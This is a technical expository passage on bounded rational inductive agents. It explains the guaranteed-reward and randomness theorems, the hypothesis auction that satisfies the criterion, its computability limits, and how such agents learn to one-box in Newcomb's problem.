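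Promises prevent this mistake. A hypothesis that recommends the highest number can promise 0.9 in rich rounds and 0.4 in poor ones. The reward from following it always equals the promise, so its record is 0 even if the agent tests it only in poor rounds. The agent must therefore come to expect 0.9 in rich rounds, and it can get that much only by taking the highest number.

One could instead try to test all policies on comparable problems, but it is hard to know which features make problems comparable. Testing one policy in even rounds and another in odd rounds would work in this example, but in another sequence the rewards could depend on whether the round is even or odd. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that for every deterministic test schedule, some sequence of problems makes the comparison misleading. Random assignment would remove the bias, as it does in a clinical trial, but the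 agent would need a source of randomness independent of the problems it faces. Oesterheld and colleagues do not want a theory of rational choice to depend on such a source.

### Options with a guaranteed reward

The argument about the sure payment generalises to any option with a known minimum. Suppose that in every round some efficient rule picks out an option aₜ, and another computes a number Lₜ, such that whenever the agent takes aₜ it receives at least Lₜ. A BRIA for the efficiently computable hypotheses then earns at least the average of the Lₜ in the limit. For every ε > 0,

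(r₁ + … + rₙ)/n ≥ (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n − ε

for all large enough n.

The proof needs only one hypothesis, the one that recommends aₜ and promises Lₜ. It is efficiently computable, so the agent has to cover it. In each round of its test set the agent took aₜ and got at least Lₜ, so no test can lower the record. The record is never negative, and coverage allows only some finite number k of rejections. In every other round the agent's estimate is at least Lₜ. In the k exceptional rounds it falls short by at most 1, which gives

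L₁ + … + Lₙ ≤ e₁ + … + eₙ + k.

If we divide both sides by n, the term k/n goes to zero as n grows. The no-overestimation condition implies that the average estimate exceeds the average reward by at most an amount that also goes to zero. The average reward is therefore at least the average of the Lₜ in the limit.

The condition on aₜ applies only to rounds in which the agent takes it, so the theorem fits a setting that leaves the reward for aₜ undefined in other rounds. The two rules must be fast, and the reward for aₜ must actually be at least Lₜ, but nobody has to prove that it is.

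This settles the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends the ten-dollar bill and promises a reward of 1 is always right, so the agent's average reward must approach 1, which means it takes the ten in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Eisenstat's solution for logical inductors required the agent to be able to prove what the ten would pay. Here the class only has to include the simple hypothesis "take the ten and get 1", provided the ten keeps paying 1. The result about one-boxing in Newcomb's problem applies the same theorem.

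Oesterheld and colleagues read the theorem as a protection against schemes for extracting money. An agent that can always secure a reward of Lₜ will on average get at least Lₜ. One such scheme is that of the seller who used two boxes to take money from a causal decision theorist. The buyer loses $1 or gains $2, or gets nothing if he declines. Adding $1 and dividing by $3 puts these outcomes on the scale from 0 to 1, so that an empty box yields 0, declining yields 1/3 and a full box yields 1. If the seller predicts three purchases in four correctly, buying yields only 1/4 on average. A BRIA that keeps meeting this seller has to average at least 1/3, so it declines in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

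This protection limits the rate of loss but not the total. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a₀ gives a guaranteed reward of 1/2, and a₁ gives nothing whenever the agent takes it. By the theorem, a BRIA that keeps facing this offer learns to average 1/2. But it also has to cover the hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1. The agent's rewards never average more than 1/2, so its estimates must be below 1 infinitely often, and in those rounds the hypothesis outpromises it. The hypothesis's record must then fall without bound. Each test lowers the record by exactly 1, so the agent must take a₁ infinitely many times, losing 1/2 each time. Every BRIA therefore falls behind a program that always takes a₀ by an unlimited amount, though ever more slowly.

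### Random and unpredictable rewards

Many options, such as a lottery ticket or a bet on a digit of pi, have no useful minimum reward because they may pay nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for truly random payoffs, the average payoff can replace the minimum. Suppose an efficient rule picks out an option aₜ in each round, the option's reward is an independent random draw, and the mean μₜ of that draw is efficiently computable. Then, with probability 1, a BRIA earns at least the average of the μₜ in the limit.

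The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends aₜ and promises μₜ − ε, or 0 if that is negative. Tests in rounds where it promises 0 can only raise its record, so the proof can ignore those rounds. By the law of large numbers, the average of rₜ − μₜ over infinitely many tests goes to zero. The hypothesis therefore gains ε per test on average, so its record eventually stays positive and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Since this holds for every ε, the agent's estimates rise to μₜ, and its rewards must rise to match them.

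An agent choosing among several lotteries with computable means thus learns to choose the one with the highest mean, which is the rule in expected utility theory. The rule follows from the criterion, without being part of it, when the agent can compute the expected values.

An agent could, however, take a lottery often and afterwards put only the losing rounds into the test set, which would give any hypothesis a bad record. The definition of a test set, read literally, does not forbid this. Oesterheld and colleagues treat the test sets as part of the agent, which must list in each round the hypotheses it is testing. For the theorem to hold, the agent must fix that list before it sees the reward.

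The digits of pi are not random, so a theorem about them needs a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random. The classical approach goes back to the mathematician Richard von Mises, who founded probability on infinite sequences of trials that he called collectives. Alonzo Church explains in *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* that each possible outcome in a collective has a definite probability, but the outcomes otherwise appear entirely at random, like the results of endless coin tosses. Von Mises used betting to make this idea precise. If a gambler uses a rule to decide before each toss whether to bet on it, the frequency of heads among the chosen tosses should be the same as in the whole sequence. Church proposed counting only the rules that a computer program could follow.

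Oesterheld and colleagues adapt this idea to bounded agents. Let yₜ be a sequence of payoffs with proposed means μₜ. Let S be any infinite set of rounds that a program can pick out in advance within a given time bound, using whatever information the agent has by then. Write Sₙ for the members of S up to round n, and |Sₙ| for their number. The payoffs are random with means μₜ, relative to that time bound, if for every such S

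(the sum of yₜ − μₜ over all t in Sₙ) / |Sₙ| → 0 as n grows.

The formula in their paper omits the division by |Sₙ|, although they describe it as an average. The division matters because after a million fair coin flips, the number of heads typically differs from half a million by several hundred. That difference tends to grow with more flips, but its ratio to the number of flips goes to zero.

With this definition, the theorem for lotteries extends to unpredictable payoffs. If the rewards the agent gets from aₜ are random relative to its own computing power, with efficiently computable means μₜ, a BRIA again earns at least the average of the μₜ. The proof is almost the same, but it doesn't require the law of large numbers. The agent computes its test sets within the time bound, so the test set for the hypothesis that promises μₜ − ε is one of the sets S in the definition, and the average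 of rₜ − μₜ over the tests goes to zero by assumption.

The payoffs must be unpredictable to the agent as well as to the hypotheses. Suppose the sure payment is 0.4 and the agent can compute the digits of pi, although no hypothesis in the class can. The agent could almost always take the 0.4 and test the bet only occasionally, in rounds where it knows the digit is 0. Every hypothesis that favours the bet would then fail every test. The agent would satisfy the criterion while earning 0.4, which is less than it would earn by betting blindly.

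Whether the digits of pi meet the condition is an open question. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no proof that a program taking less than about n steps cannot guess the n-th digit better than chance. Fair coin flips meet the condition with probability 1, because the infinite sequences from which a permitted rule can select a biased subsequence have measure zero, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness*.

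Specialists consider this a weak notion of randomness. In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville showed that a sequence can pass every test of this kind even though the running count of 0s never exceeds that of 1s, which would be very odd for a fair coin. This weakness is an advantage for the theorem, because a weaker condition covers more sequences.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version for a stricter notion of randomness, named after the mathematician Claus Schnorr, in which no computable strategy for betting at fair odds can win unlimited money on the sequence. If an option pays 0 or 1 and its payoffs are random in this sense, a BRIA averages at least 1/2. The proof shows that if an agent averaged less, a gambler could win unlimited money on the payoffs, so they wouldn't be random in Schnorr's sense. An agent that averaged less would have to keep rejecting a hypothesis that promises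 slightly less than 1/2, so 0s would have to outnumber 1s by a steady margin in the tests of that hypothesis. A gambler could therefore stake a small fraction of their money on 0 in each test round. If 55 per cent of the tests come out 0 and the stake is 5 per cent, the money grows about forty-fold over a thousand tests.

*Logical Induction* also defines unpredictability by averages over selected cases, in its theorem about the prices of remote digits. Its selection rules give each case a weight between 0 and 1, rather than including or excluding it entirely. This weight varies continuously with the market's prices, for the same reason that traders' orders must be continuous.

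### Hypotheses compared with traders

The BRIA criterion has a similar structure to non-exploitability, with hypotheses in the place of traders:

| | Logical inductor | BRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | An efficiently computable trader | An efficiently computable hypothesis |
| What it offers | Orders to buy or sell shares at the day's prices | An option to take and a promised reward |
| How it scores | The value of its holdings in each plausible world | Reward received minus reward promised, over its test set |
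| When the criterion fails | Its possible gains are unlimited and its possible losses are not | The agent rejects it infinitely often, but its record does not fall without bound along those rejections |

The record corresponds to the trader's profit, as though the hypothesis paid its promise for control of the round and kept the reward. In the auction that produces a BRIA, hypotheses actually do this. But a hypothesis only has to avoid unlimited losses, not make the unlimited profits a trader needs to show that a market is defective. The hypothesis that promises a sure payment never gains anything, but the agent still can't keep rejecting it.

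A trader can also sell, which is how the rich trader in the five-and-ten problem bet against the ten at no cost. A hypothesis can only recommend an option and promise a reward, so its only way to oppose the ten is to recommend the five. If it promises 0.5, the hypothesis that favours the ten promises more. If it promises more than 0.5, it loses every time the agent tests it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, regard both criteria as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that nobody can reliably beat a market whose prices already reflect the available information. The parallel fits logical inductors better than BRIAs, because a logical inductor's traders can bet either way on any sentence and the market publishes a price for each. A BRIA publishes only one number per round, its estimate for the option it takes.

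It therefore lacks much of what makes a logical inductor's prices look like probabilities. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), logical inductors satisfy twelve conditions that earlier writers had proposed for good reasoning about mathematics. They are designed to meet only two of these directly, that the method is computable and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten follow. The ten include several forms of coherence. The price of each sentence converges. In the limit, theorems cost $1, contradictions cost $0, and the price of "X or Y" is the sum of the prices of X and Y if the two exclude each other.

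Some coherence appears before the limit. The earlier program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but is too slow to run, so there are three sentences about its output on input n, one for each possible value. *Logical Induction* proves that the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even though no one can find out which sentence is true until long after day n. If the sum repeatedly rose clearly above $1, a trader could sell one share of each sentence, wait for the proof, pay out on exactly one share and keep the difference.

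The BRIA criterion doesn't imply this. When the agent declines a ticket on one of these sentences, it gives no estimate of the ticket's value, so there may be no estimates to add up. Suppose instead that it has to take all three tickets, one after another, but meets such a trio only around rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It may then estimate 1 for every ticket, forever, though only one in each trio pays. No hypothesis can promise more than 1, so coverage is satisfied, and the overestimation is too rare to affect the average. Oesterheld and colleagues list as an open question whether the criterion can be modified to imply coherence.

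A logical inductor's prices are also useful for more than choosing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that an agent could use the price of "my opponent will cooperate" as its degree of confidence while still searching for a proof. A BRIA has no number for that sentence unless the BRIA's reward depends on whether the sentence is true.

The two theories may still be connected. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors, combined with random or pseudo-random choices, could be used to construct BRIAs. This is plausible, since occasional exploration ensures that conditional bets are settled. However, a fixed rate of exploration would not meet the criterion. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that takes the five in 1 per cent of rounds earns 0.995 on average, and the criterion requires 1. The exploration would have to become ever rarer without stopping, as the tests of a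 bad hypothesis do.

### Rare decisions and the timing of tests

Like non-exploitability, the BRIA criterion allows any finite number of mistakes. It also allows infinitely many if they are rare enough. Suppose that in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a worthless option. It may take the worthless option every time, with an estimate of 1. Again no hypothesis can promise more, and the average overestimation goes to zero. The agent never has to learn from these mistakes, although they follow an obvious pattern.

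The criterion rules out underestimates even in such rare rounds. If the agent estimated 0.4 there, the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises 0.5 would outpromise it infinitely often without ever losing anything. But estimates can stay too high on a sparse set of rounds, which is a serious gap for an agent whose most important decisions are also its rarest. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every round has the same weight in the average, so the importance of a decision that comes up only at such intervals can't make up for its rarity.

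The agent also has wide freedom to choose when to test. The criterion requires the record of a rejected hypothesis to fall without bound, but it does not require the tests to be a fair sample. Suppose the rich rounds, with options 0.6 and 0.9, alternate with the poor rounds, with options 0.2 and 0.4. A hypothesis that always recommends the highest number and promises 0.65 is right on average, because (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. But the agent can choose to test it only in poor rounds, where the reward is 0.25 less than promised, and reject it forever on that basis.

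In this example the unfairness does little harm, because another hypothesis promises 0.9 in rich rounds and 0.4 in poor ones, and no choice of tests can discredit it. But this protection requires an efficient hypothesis that can tell rich rounds from poor ones. It disappears if the rewards are low precisely because the agent is testing. That can happen when another player knows which rounds are tests and responds to them, and two such agents can exploit this when they play against each other.

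## An auction that satisfies the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by building one. In every round, their agent holds an auction in which the hypotheses bid for the right to choose its option. Each hypothesis has some play money, called its wealth, and can't bid more than that. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money whenever it wins, so it has to wait longer and longer before it can afford another try.

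### One round of the auction

Number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let each start with a wealth of zero. A round has five steps:

1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. Its bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bid wins, and any rule for breaking ties will do.
3. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its estimate.
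4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent got.
5. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives a small allowance.

Suppose one hypothesis has a wealth of 3 and promises 0.7, while another has a wealth of 0.4 and promises 0.9. The first bids 0.7, but the second can bid only 0.4 because its bid can't exceed its wealth. The first wins, and the agent follows its recommendation with an estimate of 0.7. If the option pays 0.8, the winner's wealth rises to 3.1 before the allowance.

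A hypothesis's wealth sets only the maximum it can bid. A hypothesis with a wealth of 1,000 that promises 0.7 bids 0.7, and loses to any hypothesis that promises 0.8 and has enough wealth to cover that bid. By contrast, in the logical inductor that kept choosing the five-dollar bill, the rich trader's money directly moved the prices.

No hypothesis goes into debt, because the winner pays at most what it has and the reward is never negative. The proof that the agent does not overestimate depends on this.

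### The allowance

Write A(n, i) for the allowance that hypothesis i receives in round n. The construction works with any allowances that meet two conditions:

- Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so A(1, i) + A(2, i) + A(3, i) + … is infinite for every i.
- The total paid to all hypotheses in the first N rounds, divided by N, goes to zero as N grows.

Without the first condition, a good hypothesis could run out of money after a few unlucky coin flips and never bid again. The agent would then keep rejecting it because of a finite record, which violates coverage. The second condition prevents the agent from wasting a fixed share of its rounds. If a worthless hypothesis received 0.01 every round and needed to bid 0.5 to win, it could win one round in every fifty forever.

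Oesterheld and colleagues give the example A(n, i) = 1/(n i²) for the allowance of hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though only about as fast as the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. The sum of 1/i² over all hypotheses is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the agent pays out about 1.645/n in round n, and its average payment per round goes to zero.

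The algorithm in *Logical Induction* pays no allowances, and a copy of a trader that might have lost its whole budget stops trading for good. This is enough for non-exploitability, because a trader exploits the market only if its losses stay within some limit, and one of its copies has a budget above that limit. Coverage also requires an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis to keep testing it, and allowances fund those tests.

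### Why the agent does not overestimate

In each round, the winner pays the agent's estimate eₜ and receives the reward rₜ. All other changes in wealth come from allowances. After T rounds, therefore,

total wealth = total allowance + (r₁ − e₁) + (r₂ − e₂) + … + (r_T − e_T).

Moving the rewards and estimates to the other side gives

(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T) = total allowance − total wealth.

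No account is ever negative, so total wealth is at least zero, and the sum on the left is at most the total allowance. The hypotheses lose whatever amount the agent overestimates, and together they cannot lose more than the agent has given them. Dividing the sum by T gives the average overestimation, which goes to zero by the second condition on the allowance.

Allowances of 1/(n i²) total about 12.3 after 1,000 rounds, so the agent can have overestimated by at most about 0.012 per round on average. After a million rounds, this limit falls to about 0.000024. These figures hold for every sequence of decision problems and rewards, including one that an adversary designs to fool the agent.

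### Why the agent covers every hypothesis

The test set for a hypothesis consists of the rounds it wins. The agent follows the hypothesis's recommendation in all of them, as the definition of a test set requires.

Suppose the agent rejects the hypothesis in round T, which means that the promise p_T is higher than the estimate e_T. The estimate is the highest bid, so the hypothesis must have bid less than it promised. It can only have done so because its wealth at the start of the round was below p_T, and therefore below 1.

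Let S(T) be the total allowance that the hypothesis received before round T. Its wealth at the start of the round is S(T) plus the rewards from its earlier wins, minus its bids in those rounds. Since a bid is never higher than the promise behind it,

record before round T ≤ wealth − S(T) < p_T − S(T).

If another hypothesis wins round T, the record doesn't change. If the rejected hypothesis wins with a bid below its promise, the record changes by r_T − p_T, which leaves it below r_T − S(T). Either way, R(T) < 1 − S(T).

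The first condition on the allowance makes S(T) grow without limit. If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the record in those rounds must therefore fall below every negative number, as coverage requires. The agent also tests such a hypothesis infinitely often, because no finite number of tests could lower the record that far.

Oesterheld and colleagues' published proof differs slightly. They deduct the winner's full promise from its wealth, although the algorithm deducts only the bid. They conclude that the hypothesis's losses exceed its total allowance, when the exact bound is the total allowance minus 1. The theorem still holds because the allowance grows without limit.

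### The auction on the Simplified Adversarial Offer

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a₀ always pays 1/2, and a₁ pays nothing whenever the agent takes it. In this example, only two hypotheses compete in the auction. Hypothesis 1, the safe one, recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. Hypothesis 2, the bold one, recommends a₁ and promises 1. With the example allowances, the safe hypothesis receives 1/n in round n and the bold one receives 1/(4n). The safe hypothesis wins ties.

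| Round | Safe bid | Bold bid | Agent takes | Estimate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a₀ | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | a₁ | 0.521 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.050 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In round 5 the bold hypothesis has just enough money to win. It pays all of its 0.521 and gets nothing back, so it enters round 6 with only its round 5 allowance of 1/20. It then has to save up again from shrinking allowances, and its next wins come in rounds 34, 249, 1,837 and 13,571.

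Each of these gaps is about 7.4 times as long as the one before. Between a test in round T and the next test in round U, the bold hypothesis receives

¼ × (1/T + 1/(T + 1) + … + 1/(U − 1)) ≈ ¼ × ln(U/T).

The bold hypothesis needs slightly more than 0.5 to win, so ln(U/T) must reach about 2, which makes U about e² ≈ 7.39 times T. If the hypothesis were third on the list instead of second, its allowance would be 1/(9n), and each test would come about 90 times as late as the last.

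In the first million rounds, the agent tests the bold hypothesis seven times and loses 0.5 each time compared with taking a₀, for a total loss of 3.5. The number of tests and the total loss grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Each test lowers the bold hypothesis's record by 1 but costs it about 0.5 in play money, so after a million rounds its record is −7 and it has spent about 3.5.

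The agent never believes the promise of 1, even when it follows the bold hypothesis's recommendation. In round 5 its estimate is 0.521, the most that the hypothesis could stake.

The safe hypothesis gets back exactly what it pays in every round it wins after the first, so its allowances accumulate. After a million rounds, its wealth is about 14.9. If it then switched to recommending a₁ and promising 1, it could win about fifteen rounds in a row before running out of money. A hypothesis with a good record can therefore mislead the agent for a while. The bound on overestimation already allows for this because it counts all the allowance ever paid, including what the hypotheses have saved.

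### Keeping the agent computable

As described so far, the auction would have to collect bids from infinitely many hypotheses in every round. But a hypothesis with no money can't bid above zero, so the agent can ignore it until its first allowance. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore change their example to pay 1/(n i²) only to hypotheses numbered below n. Each hypothesis misses only finitely many payments, so its total is still unlimited. In any round, only finitely many hypotheses are active, meaning they have started to receive money. The agent runs each of these, finds the highest bid and updates the accounts.

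An efficiently computable hypothesis takes at most C × g(t) steps in round t, where the constant C depends on the hypothesis. If b(t) hypotheses are active and the largest of their constants is C(t), running them all takes at most b(t) × C(t) × g(t) steps. Both b(t) and C(t) have to grow without limit, because every hypothesis must eventually become active. The designer can make them grow as slowly as desired by admitting new hypotheses less often. For example, if hypothesis k joins in round 2^(2^k), only four are active after a million rounds, and the fifth joins after about four billion.

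The first theorem about the construction generalizes this. If g grows at least as fast as the logarithm, then for any easily computed function q(t) that grows without limit, however slowly, there is a BRIA whose running time is at most a constant times g(t) × q(t).

The theorem also requires that a program can list the class of hypotheses, which is possible for the efficiently computable ones. The listing program goes through every pair of a program and a whole number C, runs the paired program for at most C × g(t) steps, and enters a promise of 0 if it hasn't finished. Every efficiently computable hypothesis appears on this list. *Logical Induction* lists its traders in a similar way, using pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit.

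No program can do the same for the class of all computable hypotheses. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the standard argument for functions of whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as f₁, f₂, f₃, and so on. Then the function whose value at x is fₓ(x) + 1 is also computable and always returns an answer. But it differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and likewise from every other function on the list, so the list was incomplete. Listing every program, including those that never finish, doesn't help, because the auction could wait forever for a bid.

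### Why the agent is slower than its hypotheses

The agent needs the extra factor q(t). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA for all hypotheses computable within a constant times g(t) steps can't itself run within a constant times g(t) steps. The theorem assumes that the agent infinitely often faces at least two options while estimating less than 1. Some such assumption is necessary, because if every option always gave a reward of 1, an agent that always took the first option and estimated 1 would be a BRIA and would run very fast.

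Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent is fast enough to belong to the class. Then the class also contains a contrarian hypothesis, which runs the agent's program in each round to find the agent's choice and estimate. If there are at least two options and the estimate is below 1, the hypothesis recommends an option the agent will not take and promises 1. Otherwise it promises 0.

The contrarian hypothesis outpromises the agent infinitely often. The agent never tests a promise of 1, because doing so would require taking an option that it does not take. It can test the hypothesis only in rounds where the hypothesis promises 0, and those tests can't lower the hypothesis's record. The agent therefore fails to cover the contrarian hypothesis, which contradicts the assumption that it is a BRIA. This argument does not apply to an agent that is slower than every hypothesis, because no hypothesis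 has enough time to run the agent.

By the two theorems, an agent can satisfy the criterion if it is slower than its hypotheses by any factor that grows without bound, but not if it is slower only by a constant factor.

Hilary Putnam used the same method of proof in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method of inductive reasoning, as Sterkenburg describes. Suppose a program predicts the next bit of any sequence by giving a probability to 0 and to 1. We can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. This sequence is computable, because we only need to run the program to build it, and the program never learns to predict it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* contains a similar result, that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence it cannot predict at all.

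For prediction, the usual remedy is to take a weighted average of many predictors, with more weight on those that do well. Sterkenburg shows that such a combination can do almost as well as the best predictor in it, on any sequence, but a combination of all computable predictors is not itself computable. The auction has the same limitation, since an auction that works for a class of hypotheses cannot itself belong to that class.

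### Waiting times and the size of the allowance

The auction avoids the parts of the logical induction algorithm that take the most computation. It doesn't have to search for suitable prices, because the bids don't depend on one another. It also doesn't have to work out possible losses in every plausible world, because the agent settles each account with a reward it has already received.

However, learning can be so slow that no real agent would last long enough to reach the excellent behaviour this auction produces in the limit. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, and hypothesis number 10 has found another that always pays 0.6. The hypothesis can't win until its wealth exceeds 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(100n) in round n, that takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. Once it has won, it collects 0.6, has enough wealth to back its full promise from then on, and wins every round.

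With a larger allowance, hypotheses win sooner. If hypothesis i receives 1/(√n × i²) in round n, both conditions still hold, and hypothesis number 10 first wins after about 660 rounds. But the agent also spends more rounds following bad advice. The bound on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises from 0.012 to about 0.10. On the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent would test the bold hypothesis about 1,000 times in the first million rounds, instead of seven times. Both schedules produce a BRIA, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer either one.

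No schedule makes it practical to consider all efficiently computable hypotheses. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, so a list ordered by length reaches a typical one only at around that position. Even with the larger allowance, such a program would need more than 10¹¹⁸ rounds to save up 0.5. A designer who wanted to use the auction would need a short list with the most promising hypotheses near the top. Choosing this list amounts to choosing a prior, and it resembles ordering the traders in a logical inductor. In the five-and-ten problem, though, the order of the hypotheses affects only how long the agent takes to learn. Wherever "take the ten and get 1" is on the list, it eventually saves enough to win, and from then on it gets back everything it pays.

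Part of the auction's slowness comes from its setting. Each round gives information about only one recommended option, and only the winner is scored. A method that takes a weighted average of predictors can score every predictor in every round, because the next bit shows how good each forecast was. Sterkenburg gives a bound for this method. Under a standard way of scoring probability forecasts, its total loss exceeds that of any predictor in the average by at most a constant, which depends only on that predictor's starting weight.

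### Other auction formats

The winner in this construction pays its own bid, as in a first-price sealed-bid auction. This format encourages human bidders to offer less than the prize is worth to them, so that they keep the difference if they win. A hypothesis can also underbid, by promising 0.5 for an option that yields 0.6. But a sufficiently rich class also contains a hypothesis that recommends the same option and promises 0.59, and the auction eventually lets it outbid the first.

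Oesterheld and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose the format mainly for its simplicity, and that a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, would do just as well. For a small class of hypotheses this seems too quick. The proofs above use the fact that the winner's payment and the agent's estimate are the same number, and a second-price auction separates the payment from the highest bid. Suppose one hypothesis recommends and promises a sure 0.5, and another recommends an option that always pays 0.6. The second wins, pays 0.5 and gains 0.1 per round, whatever it promises above 0.5. The agent can then choose its estimate in two ways:

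- If it estimates the highest bid, a hypothesis that promises 1 makes it overestimate by 0.4 in every round.
- If it estimates the price paid, a hypothesis that accurately promises 0.6 outpromises it forever with a record of zero, and the agent fails to cover it.

Copies of a hypothesis that bid against each other can close this gap by pushing the second-highest bid up towards the highest. A large class contains many such copies, so the footnote may well be right for the classes that Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind. The second-price format is also more attractive when the bidders learn what to bid, as in the "cloned Vickrey society" of *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), because a bidder in a single second-price auction can't gain by bidding more or less than the prize is worth to it.

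The same footnote mentions combinatorial auctions, in which participants bid on bundles of items. These could let the agent optimise across several decisions, whereas the basic auction sells each round separately.

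## One-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem

A BRIA that repeatedly faces a reliable predictor learns to take one box. Oesterheld and colleagues mention this in one sentence, as a consequence of their theorem about options with a guaranteed reward. The result holds as long as no hypothesis can compute the prediction before the agent chooses. If a hypothesis can, the agent learns to take both boxes, and then earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.9 when the predictor is accurate.

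### A predictor that is always right

As before, the transparent box contains 0.1 and the opaque box contains either 0.9 or nothing. If the predictor never errs, the agent receives 0.9 when it takes only the opaque box and 0.1 when it takes both.

One-boxing therefore guarantees a reward of 0.9. By the guaranteed-reward theorem, a BRIA for the efficiently computable hypotheses averages at least 0.9 per round in the limit. Two-boxing yields only 0.1, and no round yields more than 0.9, so the share of rounds in which the agent two-boxes must shrink to zero.

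The auction can also include a hypothesis based on the causal argument for two-boxing. A causal decision theorist who had seen the opaque box full round after round might write one that recommends taking both boxes and promises 1. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis, as it does the promise of 1 in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. But the predictor foresees each test and leaves the opaque box empty, so the hypothesis earns only 0.1 and its record falls by 0.9 each time.

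Suppose the auction has only two hypotheses, with the example allowances of 1/(n i²). The first on the list recommends one box and promises 0.9. The second is the causal theorist's hypothesis, which needs slightly more than 0.9 in play money to win a round and gets back only 0.1. It wins in rounds 22, 528, 12,942 and 317,489, so in the first million rounds the agent takes both boxes four times and loses 3.2 in total compared with a program that always takes one box.

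Garrabrant's exploring agent, built from a logical inductor, also took the extra money occasionally. It reached the opposite conclusion because its predictor could not foresee these experiments.

### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the predictor is right with probability q in each round, independently of the other rounds and of the agent's choice. One-boxing then averages 0.9q, and two-boxing averages 0.1 + 0.9(1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q.

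| Probability that the predictor is right | Average from one box | Average from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.556 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

One-boxing no longer has a useful guaranteed minimum, so the result depends on the theorem for lotteries. By that theorem, a BRIA averages at least as much as the better of the two options with probability 1. It therefore learns to take one box if q is above 5/9 (about 0.556) and both boxes if q is below that. An evidential decision theorist has the same threshold. With Nozick's original prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is only 0.5005.

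In the usual statement of the problem, including the one in Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, the agent knows from the start that the predictor is highly reliable. But a BRIA does not need to be told the value of q. If q is 0.9, a hypothesis that recommends one box and promises 0.80 gains 0.01 per test on average and stays solvent, while one that promises 0.82 loses 0.01 per test on average and eventually runs out of money.

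The errors don't have to be truly random, but the agent must be unable to predict them. Suppose the predictor is wrong in every tenth round, whatever the agent does. It is still right 90 per cent of the time, but in rounds 10, 20, 30 and so on, two-boxing pays 1 and one-boxing pays nothing. A hypothesis can recommend two-boxing in those rounds and promise 1, recommend one-boxing in the others and promise 0.9, and always be right. The agent must then average at least 0.91, which it can do only by following the same pattern.

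Overall accuracy can also be misleading. A predictor that always predicts one-boxing is right 99 per cent of the time about an agent that takes one box in 99 rounds out of 100. Yet this predictor always fills the opaque box, so two-boxing pays 1 and the agent learns to take both. Whether one-boxing pays more on average depends on how much more often the opaque box is full when the agent takes one box than when it takes two. Let a be the probability that the box is full in a round of one-boxing, and b the probability that it is full in a round of two-boxing. One-boxing pays more on average if 0.9a > 0.9b + 0.1, that is, if a − b > 1/9.

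### The sense in which a BRIA is evidential

An evidential decision theorist would compare these two probabilities, since a and b describe what each act is evidence for. A BRIA makes the same choice because its tests measure the reward that follows an act in the rounds when the agent performs it. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) makes the same point about a simpler learner that follows the law of effect, repeating acts that were followed by high rewards in similar problems. Such a learner comes to choose as evidential decision theory recommends. Oesterheld calls this result trivial to prove but notes that people often find it surprising.

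The guaranteed-reward theorem is evidential in the same way, because its condition concerns only the rounds in which the agent takes the option.

But a BRIA reaches these choices differently from a standard evidential decision theorist, who works them out from conditional probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a recent agent of the standard kind. The agent has a model that estimates the probability of the next observation given the history and a possible act, and it adopts the policy that is best according to those probabilities. One reason the paper gives for this approach is that current machine learning models already estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions.

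A BRIA has no conditional probabilities, only an estimate for the option it takes, so it never has to divide by the probability of an act it will almost certainly not perform. Oesterheld and colleagues know of no formal account from decision theorists of how to assign the conditional probabilities that Newcomb-like problems require. The 2025 framework has a formal rule for using these probabilities, but a bounded agent still has to obtain them, and it has little evidence about acts it never tries.

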